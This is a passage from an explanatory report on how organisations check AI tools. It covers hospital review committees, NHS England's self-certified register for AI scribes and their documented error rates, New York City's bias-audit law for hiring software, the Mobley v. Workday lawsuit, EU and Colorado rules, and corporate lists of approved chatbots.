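The next step is to simulate what would happen if the hospital used the model. Suppose it flagged 100 patients a week but the clinic had time to test only 20. A more accurate model would help the clinic choose the right 20, but it would not help the other 80. Hiring a nurse to do more tests might find more disease than improving the model. This can't be seen from an AUC, which is calculated without regard to how many staff are available.

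The reviewers then estimate the costs, judge whether the hospital could sustain them, and plan how to introduce and monitor the tool. When Callahan and colleagues wrote, two of the six tools they describe had moved on to planning and implementation. So the method is more than a formality, but six cases from one wealthy academic hospital cannot show how well it would work elsewhere.

Many other hospitals report having a committee. In the national survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI named a committee or task force as responsible for evaluating it, 60% named heads of departments and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group, and about a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check financial models. But each group in a bank has a defined role. If four groups in a hospital share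 a vague responsibility, each may assume that another has looked at the data.

### Chatbots outside the hospital's approval

Committees like Stanford's review tools that somebody proposes to install, but a doctor can ask a chatbot on a phone about a drug interaction without any such proposal. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, is free to verified American clinicians, so doctors can use it without their hospital buying it. The company said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it daily, but did not say how much of this use hospitals had approved.

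In a survey that the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer released in early 2026, about two-fifths of health workers and managers said they knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI tools, and nearly a fifth said they had done so themselves. Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI reference tool to hospitals, so it benefits if they worry about the alternatives. But people may be reluctant to admit to breaking their employer's rules, so the true share of users could be higher.

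The dangers depend on how clinicians use the chatbot. Asking for the usual dose of an antibiotic is much like looking it up in a reference book, and a wrong answer may be easy to catch. Pasting in a patient's notes sends confidential data to a company that may have no agreement with the hospital to protect it. If the answer influences treatment, the patient's record may not show that AI was involved, which would prevent the hospital from investigating a mistake properly.

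Hospitals have some advantages over schools. Doctors can lose their licences or face lawsuits for careless treatment, whereas a pupil who uses a forbidden chatbot risks far less. Hospitals can also block websites on their own computers and offer an approved chatbot good enough to make the forbidden ones unattractive. Neither measure shows what staff do on their own phones. The American Hospital Association's questions don't cover that either, because they are only about models built into the records software or launched from it.

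## England's health service: approving AI note-taking tools

American hospitals mostly decide for themselves which AI tools to trust. In England, most hospitals and general practitioner (GP) practices work within the National Health Service (NHS), and its national leadership body, NHS England, can set requirements for all of them. NHS England has created a national register for AI note-taking tools, but suppliers certify themselves, and each hospital or practice still has to do its own checks.

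AI note-taking tools are called ambient scribes, or ambient voice technology in NHS documents. A scribe records and transcribes a consultation. A language model then picks out what seems relevant and drafts the clinical note. Many products also draft letters or suggest the codes that health records use for diagnoses. The clinician should correct the draft before saving it. About 40% of GPs in the UK say they have used a scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

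### Errors in the notes

An AI scribe can invent something nobody said, leave out something important, or attribute a statement to the wrong person. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped the first word, so the patient heard that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. In another, the scribe recorded that the doctor had advised the patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

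In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026). Of the rated drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misused or misattributed something said in the visit. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In 19 drafts (5.3%), doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

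The doctors were volunteers judging their own consultations from memory, so they may have missed some omissions. The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes, 15% of which the doctors had left unchanged. Some of those notes probably needed no changes, since two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns, but the editing data don't show whether the doctors had read them.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an error rate that looks much lower. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences written by language models and found that 1.47% were invented. The omission rate was 3.45%. But these rates are per sentence, and in notes of 20 sentences, 1.47% is about one invention in every three or four notes. Of the inventions, 44% could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

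These figures don't show that scribes make medical records worse, because doctors also forget things and mishear patients. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), one patient said that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The watchdog concluded that it was unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

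Patients who need an interpreter probably face a higher risk than others. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes in simulated visits with an interpreter. The interpreter made ten mistakes in relaying the patient's words, and one scribe repeated eight of them in its note while the other repeated all ten. The sample is tiny, but a doctor who does not speak the patient's language would have difficulty catching such mistakes.

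### Who checks what

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, last revised in July 2026, divides the checks between the supplier and the organisation using the product. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, is involved with only some products.

| Check | Who does it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129, a clinical safety standard | Manufacturer | How the product could harm patients |
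| DCB0160, a clinical safety standard | Hospital or practice | How using the product there could harm patients |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | Supplier completes it, buyer reviews it | Clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, ease of use |
| Data protection impact assessment | Hospital or practice | What happens to recordings and notes, and on what legal basis |
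| Medical device registration | Manufacturer, with the MHRA | Products with a medical purpose, such as suggesting diagnoses |

The two safety standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device. Both require a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. The manufacturer and the hospital must each write their own because they know different things. A manufacturer can test whether its software confuses two drugs with similar names, but it cannot know that one clinic posts letters to patients before the consultant has read them, which would make the same confusion far more dangerous.

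### Before the first consultation

A GP practice that wants to introduce an AI scribe first needs a clinical safety officer, who examines the supplier's safety case and starts a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what the practice will do about it. The practice must also complete the data protection assessment. A small practice can ask for help from its integrated care board, the body that plans NHS services in its area. As of July 2026, NHS England was still preparing templates for hazard logs and safety cases, so early adopters had to write their own or borrow existing ones.

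The scribe must also connect to the practice's patient records, because copying and pasting can put a note in the wrong patient's file. The practice should check that the product works with its patients' accents and speech impairments. The practice must set its own measures of accuracy, train its doctors to review every draft, and plan regular audits of finished notes. NHS England wants this monitoring to be independent of the manufacturer's. These rules also apply to pilots, which may last at most four months.

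The contract should settle who pays if the note-taking tool contributes to harm, since the practice may be liable to the patient regardless of what the supplier did. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, also tells boards to secure the right to audit suppliers and to deal with new risks when the AI model changes.

Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that patients need to know about the recording, but the practice does not need their explicit consent. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, however, 81% wanted clinicians to tell them about an AI scribe and ask for consent. Telling patients may also improve safety, because several patients had found errors that their clinicians had missed.

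### From a warning to a register

Many of these requirements date from April 2025, when NHS England first published guidance on scribes, as HTN reported in *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The government was then encouraging the NHS to use the tools. Within two months, NHS England warned that doctors were using products that did not meet its standards.

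Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote in June that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. He ordered NHS organisations to stop dealing with suppliers that did not comply. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* adds that the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using such products. Local organisations therefore had a strong reason to check whether a product complied, but they had little help in doing so.

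The register followed on January 16, 2026. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced it with 19 suppliers, and its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 by October 8. They include Microsoft, Accurx, Heidi Health and Tortus, as well as specialists such as Dentistry Dashboard.

Suppliers declare that they meet the criteria and upload their evidence, which NHS organisations can read. NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the products. Unlike the Joint Commission's certification of American hospitals, a listing does not involve an outside assessment. Local organisations still make all assurance and purchasing decisions, so a practice that picks a scribe from the register still has to do everything described above.

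### When a scribe is a medical device

Under NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the register was at first open only to products in Class I, the lowest-risk category of medical device. The MHRA removed the basis for that rule on July 29, 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device, as is an AI agent that saves the note and orders tests without a clinician's approval.

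Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's claims as much as on the software. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises conversations counts as a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Without such a claim, the same product would not count as one.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that even a plain summary involves judgement, since the software selects what is important enough to include. The College also expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and trusts. The first point is persuasive because a doctor who relies on a note that omits a patient's weight loss may miss a serious illness, even if the vendor made only modest claims for the scribe.

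But the old rule offered less protection than its name suggests. Only devices in higher classes need certification by an outside body, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes Tortus's scribe as "self-declared" Class I. Registration therefore did not mean that anyone independent had tested the notes. The more important loss is oversight after a sale. Makers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but these device rules do not apply to the maker of a scribe that only summarises.

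Hospitals' own incident reports therefore matter more, but they may not be reliable yet. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, began an inquiry into scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

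### Time saved

NHS England says AI scribes could save clinicians up to two or three minutes per consultation. Much of the English evidence comes from a study that Great Ormond Street Hospital led and NHS England sponsored at nine London sites. It covered more than 17,000 patient encounters between June 2024 and February 2025, all with Tortus's scribe. According to the hospital's *GOSH led trial of AI scribe technology shows transformative benefits*, clinicians spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. In a ten-minute GP appointment, 8.2% is about 49 seconds, so most of a three-minute saving would have to come from less writing afterwards.

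TORTUS, the vendor, reports that emergency doctors and other clinicians at a London teaching hospital saw 13.4% more patients per shift when they used its scribe. The study covered 4,664 encounters but only 24 clinicians, so a few unusually fast or enthusiastic ones could have influenced the result.

Time savings elsewhere have been smaller. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study in Asia in which observers timed clinicians, found that a scribe cut documentation time by 0.8 minutes but did not shorten consultations. Clinicians chose which sessions to use the scribe in, which could have biased the comparison, although the patients seen with and without it looked similar. Peek, Woodward and colleagues (2026), in *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?*, warn that research on scribes often relies on weak study designs.

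Measuring only the time saved can also make the least careful users look best, because a doctor who signs a draft without reading it saves more time than one who checks every drug name. An evaluation should measure both the minutes saved and the errors left in the final note.

### One list or many local decisions

The strongest argument for a central list is that it would spare thousands of practices from separately examining the same 30 products, which many lack the staff to do well. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that many hospital trusts lacked the resources or skills to assess electronic prescribing systems properly, and that safety lessons often spread through informal networks. Hospitals are unlikely to find scribes much easier to assess, and a small GP practice has fewer specialists than a hospital.

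A national buyer could also bargain harder. NHS England has used some of this power by requiring tools to connect to patient records before they can be listed on the register. But the register is not a purchasing agreement, and each organisation negotiates its own contract, so the NHS gives up much of the bargaining power its size could bring.

Ontario's central list went further than England's because the province's procurement agency tested the scribes. Bidders received two simulated consultations and submitted the notes their software produced. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded the wrong drug, nine invented information, and 17 missed mental health details in at least one of the tests.

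The agency approved them anyway because of how it scored the bids. A presence in Ontario counted for 30% of the points and accuracy for 4%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero for it and still join the list. Vendors also ran the recordings through their software unsupervised, so they could have made several attempts and submitted the best one.

A bad central decision can harm patients at every practice that trusts the list, while a bad local one harms only one organisation's patients. Self-certification makes wider harm more likely if busy staff mistake a listing for approval. But a central body that learns of a fault can warn everyone at once. It can also compare products, which a practice trying one scribe cannot do. Ontario's test was useful because it made that comparison, even though the agency ignored what it had learned.

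England would do better to centralise more of the testing. NHS England could run the same recordings through all 30 products under supervision, including recordings with regional accents, interpreters and similar-sounding drugs, then publish the error rates and exclude the worst products. It would have to repeat the test when suppliers changed their models. Practices could then concentrate on what a national test cannot cover, such as whether the product works with their own records and patients, and whether their doctors read the notes before signing them.

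## Hiring software: making employers responsible for audits

A hospital has its own reasons to test a sepsis alert, because it treats the patients the alert misses. An employer has less reason to test software that screens job applicants, since it may never hear of the good candidates the software rejects. New York City tried to give employers a reason with Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021. The law makes employers responsible for having such software audited for bias every year. It was the first law anywhere to require this of commercial hiring tools.

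### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates and which "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

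Suppose a company ranks applicants by a software score, a written test and references. If the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the law applies. If the company changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the test and 33% for references, the law no longer applies, although the same software may still push the same people down the list.

An employer whose tool is covered has three duties:

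- An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to make or sell it, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

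The city began enforcing these duties in July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the vendor is not responsible for the audit, though it may arrange one for its customers. The FAQ also states that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

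The city aimed the law at employers partly because it has power over businesses on its own territory but not over software companies based elsewhere. This leaves the duty with the party that knows less about the software. Employers and their auditors usually don't have direct access to the vendor's system or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city does not approve or license these auditors.

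### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate.

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 24% divided by 40%, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. To meet this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule", the tool would have had to select at least 32 women. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

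Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they include 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

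The ratio also does not measure whether a tool identifies good workers. An employer that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unfair either, since more applicants from one group may hold a licence that the job requires. An employer that wanted to know whether a tool predicts performance would have to compare its scores with how well people later did the work. But the employer cannot see how the applicants it rejected would have performed, whereas Michigan's researchers could look up what happened to the patients the sepsis alert had missed.

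The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. They also examine one tool at a time. If applicants must pass two tools in a row, each with a ratio of 0.85, the combined ratio could be about 0.72.

Small groups are also hard to audit because one person can change the result substantially. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids reading too much into results for a few people, but it can mean that nobody checks how the tool treats them.

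Another of the department's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Its ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that table and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though the table would be useful evidence for any applicant who wanted to sue.

### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices that employers had to publish. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. In total, they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had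 posted a notice.

The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also included employers already known from a pilot search for published audits, so the rate among similar companies may be even lower than 5%. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

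These figures cannot establish widespread lawbreaking. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. It may also have complied by emailing its notice, or posted everything on a page that is hard to find. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers therefore can't count the employers that break the law.

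Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They could be right, because the law's definition is narrow enough that two employers can use the same product and only one of them needs an audit.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Selective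 publication is the most likely explanation, though the researchers could not prove it.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, including reports from about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination.

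The 53% and the 9 in 386 measure different things. A single low ratio puts a whole audit among the 53%, and one audit can contain more than 20 ratios because it covers each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The later study also covered many more audits.

Missing data made even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors are not allowed to guess it. The tool that selected 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women might also have had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, its selection rate for women would be 24 out of 150, or 16%, and the ratio would be 0.4. If they were all women whom it selected, the rate would be 49% and the ratio about 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They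 acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Other audits did not describe the employer's own applicants. The city allows "test data" when there is too little real data, but sets no standard for it. One auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, so the scores did not measure anything about the tool. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

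Employers may also legally combine their data with that of other companies using the same tool, which can make small samples more reliable. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from HireVue, a hiring software company, and some of the results appeared to come from the same analyses. But if JetBlue set a higher passing score than Pfizer, a shared audit would not show how either company's applicants had fared.

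### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied on complaints to find violations. When the auditors called the city's 311 information line about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place instead of the department. A working phone line would still have been of limited use, since rejected applicants can rarely tell whether software was involved, let alone whether the law covered it.

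The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Null compliance does not excuse this failure, because these companies had posted their audits publicly.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stronger enforcement as a result. DCI sells bias audits, including those of the HireVue tools, so it benefits if employers also expect stronger enforcement.

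The law has had some effect without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants are better off depends on how these employers now choose among them, and no one has to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters.

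### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 does not cover software vendors, but a federal lawsuit in California may hold one responsible. Workday sells software that many employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the algorithm kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026).

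American employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, so Mobley had to explain why it should also bind Workday, their software supplier. He argued that employers had handed Workday part of the job of choosing staff, which made it their agent. Workday answered that it only provides tools, and that its customers set the criteria and decide whom to hire.

In July 2024 the court allowed the agent theory to go forward. It reasoned that, if Mobley's account was true, the software went beyond carrying out an employer's instructions and took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The court rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 it provisionally let him pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

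In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd", because the California company would then apparently be subject to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

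There is a good practical argument for making vendors liable. An applicant who fails to impress one company's recruiter can try another company, but an applicant whom a widely used program ranks too low may be ranked by the same program at the next one. The vendor has access to the model and is best placed to notice such a pattern. But an employer can set an unreasonable passing score or add a requirement that excludes older people, and a vendor liable for these choices might sensibly refuse to let customers change any settings.

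Treating Workday as an agent would not release the employers from responsibility, and each side could answer for what it controlled. The case also addresses age and disability, which New York's audits do not measure. But a lawsuit is a slow way to check software. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether he is right.

### Duties in Europe and Colorado

Other laws also place duties on deployers, but ask different things of them.

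| Law | What an employer must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, notify candidates | In force, with weak enforcement up to mid-2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow the provider's instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, inform workers and candidates | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notify people, explain unfavourable decisions, offer human review, keep records | Applies from January 1, 2027 |

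The European Union's AI Act classes most recruitment software as high-risk. Under Article 26, an employer using it must assign trained people to oversee it and make sure any data the employer supplies is suitable. An employer that has reason to think the software poses a serious risk must stop using it and tell the provider. The provider does most of the testing, before it sells the software. The employer's job is therefore closer to monitoring than to auditing, which suits an organisation that can see how its recruiters use a tool but not how the tool was built.

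These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers delayed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). By the time of that update, they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and says Brussels has only bought time. The delay is easier to defend for providers, who need standards to test against, than for employers, who hardly need a standard to put a competent person in charge of a hiring tool.

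Colorado has not yet enforced an AI law of this kind. It passed one in 2024, but repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The old law never took effect, and the new one is narrower, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new law.

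*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, has the clearest description of the new duties. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data it was trained on. An employer must notify people before using the system in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". These duties do not include a regular bias test like New York's.

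Colorado's definition is likely to be harder to avoid. The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people, and has more than a trivial effect. The company that lowered its software score to 33% would escape New York's law but probably not Colorado's. In August 2026 the state's Attorney General asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for this test. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wants the test narrowed, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

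Enforcement will be lenient at first. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and until 2030 most violators get 60 days to fix the violation. The Attorney General has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this promise is too vague for the Chamber's members to plan around, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Businesses have a fair complaint about the timing, because the final rules will appear only shortly before the law takes effect. But careless employers may also conclude from the Attorney General's promise that they have little to fear.

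### When a duty leads to a real check

New York's experience suggests that a law should first define who is covered. As long as each employer decides privately whether the law applies, a regulator cannot tell an exempt company from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues would cover any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A city could also require employers to register if they use such software but consider themselves exempt, and to give their reasons. This would be little work for an honest employer and would give the regulator a written statement to compare with a demonstration of the tool.

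The regulator also has to read what employers send it. The Comptroller's staff found 17 times as many potential problems as the city did in the same documents, without new powers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public collection in a standard format and keep old versions available. At present a company can replace last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody can see whether the tool has improved.

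Deciding what should follow from a bad result is harder. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio. That would give employers a reason to fix or drop a biased tool, but also a reason to choose flattering data, and the audits with invented applicants show how easy this can be. A minimum would therefore need stricter rules on data first. Alternatively, a safe harbour could protect employers from lawsuits over results they publish. More employers might then publish honestly, but applicants like Mobley would lose evidence they need. A narrower version could protect only employers that correct the tool within a few months.

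Even a weak duty may lead employers to think about the tools they use. Wright and colleagues expect the law to do most good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. That may have happened at the company that stopped using its tools in New York, but an employer can also buy a finished audit from its vendor and post it without considering these questions.

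Under Colorado's approach, rejected applicants will learn that software played a part in the decision, which New York's complaints system did not tell them. Its weak point is the human review, because a recruiter can technically review a decision by spending 30 seconds confirming a low score. Regulators could ask employers to record how often a review changes the outcome, just as some hospitals have been advised to record when staff overrule a model. If reviewers at a large company almost never change a decision, the Attorney General would have good reason to ask how long they spend on each review.

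## Workplace lists of approved tools and the arrival of AI agents

Many large employers restricted chatbots in early 2023, though no law required it. An employer has more to lose when its staff paste company secrets into a chatbot than when its hiring software rejects a good applicant, a mistake it may never notice.

### Samsung's ban and what replaced it

In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics' chip division found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT, as Jo reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (2023). *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes one employee who reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT while asking for help with a faulty database, and another who shared an entire meeting to get minutes of it. OpenAI could use such material to train later models.

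Samsung then barred staff in its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and televisions, from using ChatGPT and its rivals on computers, tablets and phones at work. They could still use chatbots outside the office but could not enter work-related information, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Samsung could fire staff who broke the rules. Amazon had already warned its staff in January, and some Wall Street banks had acted in February, as Carrier Management (2023) noted.

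Samsung called the ban temporary, and in June 2026 the same division gave its employees ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. It had first tested candidate services with about 2,500 people, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) adds that all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea received ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

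Companies can now buy business accounts for chatbots, which typically keep the customer's data out of training and let the employer manage who has access. Workplace lists therefore often specify the type of account as well as the product. Asia Business Daily's *Control Begins at the AI Input Stage* reports that Naver Webtoon, a Korean comics platform, told its staff not to use the free version of Google AI Studio because of the risk to data they entered.

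Outright bans now seem to be rare, at least in Germany, according to *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, in which the economic research institute ZEW describes its 2026 survey of businesses. But 16% of firms in the information sector and 23% of manufacturers explicitly allowed generative AI without providing it, so their staff have to use their own accounts, which the employer cannot manage. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which 47% of US employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier. One in five did not know whether it had, and an approval list can do little for employees who are unaware of the tools on it.

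### How a company enforces its list

Suppose an engineer wants to paste some source code into a chatbot. The company can use several kinds of control:

- Single sign-on makes staff log in to approved tools with their work account. The company decides who has access and can cut it off when someone leaves.
- A network filter blocks the websites of unapproved tools. The Korean mobile carrier LG Uplus did this to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025, but could only ask employees not to use it on their personal computers, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Korean IT Companies to AI Main Ministry*.
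- Data-loss software inspects what staff paste or upload, and stops material that looks like card numbers, say, or files marked confidential. It may miss a trade secret that an employee has reworded.
- Administrator settings turn off features inside an approved tool, such as its connection to the company's shared files.
- Logs record who used the tool and sometimes what they typed, so the company can investigate a leak.

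These controls mainly address data leaving the firm and might well have stopped the leaks at Samsung. They do very little about wrong or harmful output. If the engineer's approved chatbot writes code with a security hole, the sign-on works, the filter has nothing to block, and the log records an ordinary conversation. The paid version of a chatbot may be just as wrong as the free one when both run the same model. A list can also miss AI features that vendors add to approved software, as Los Angeles schools found.

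The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey in 47 countries, found that 56% of employees who used AI had made mistakes in their work because of it, and two-thirds had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey did not measure how serious the mistakes were, and people also make many mistakes without AI. But an employer that checks only where its data goes will not find out whether AI has made its work better or worse.

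### How many people use unapproved tools

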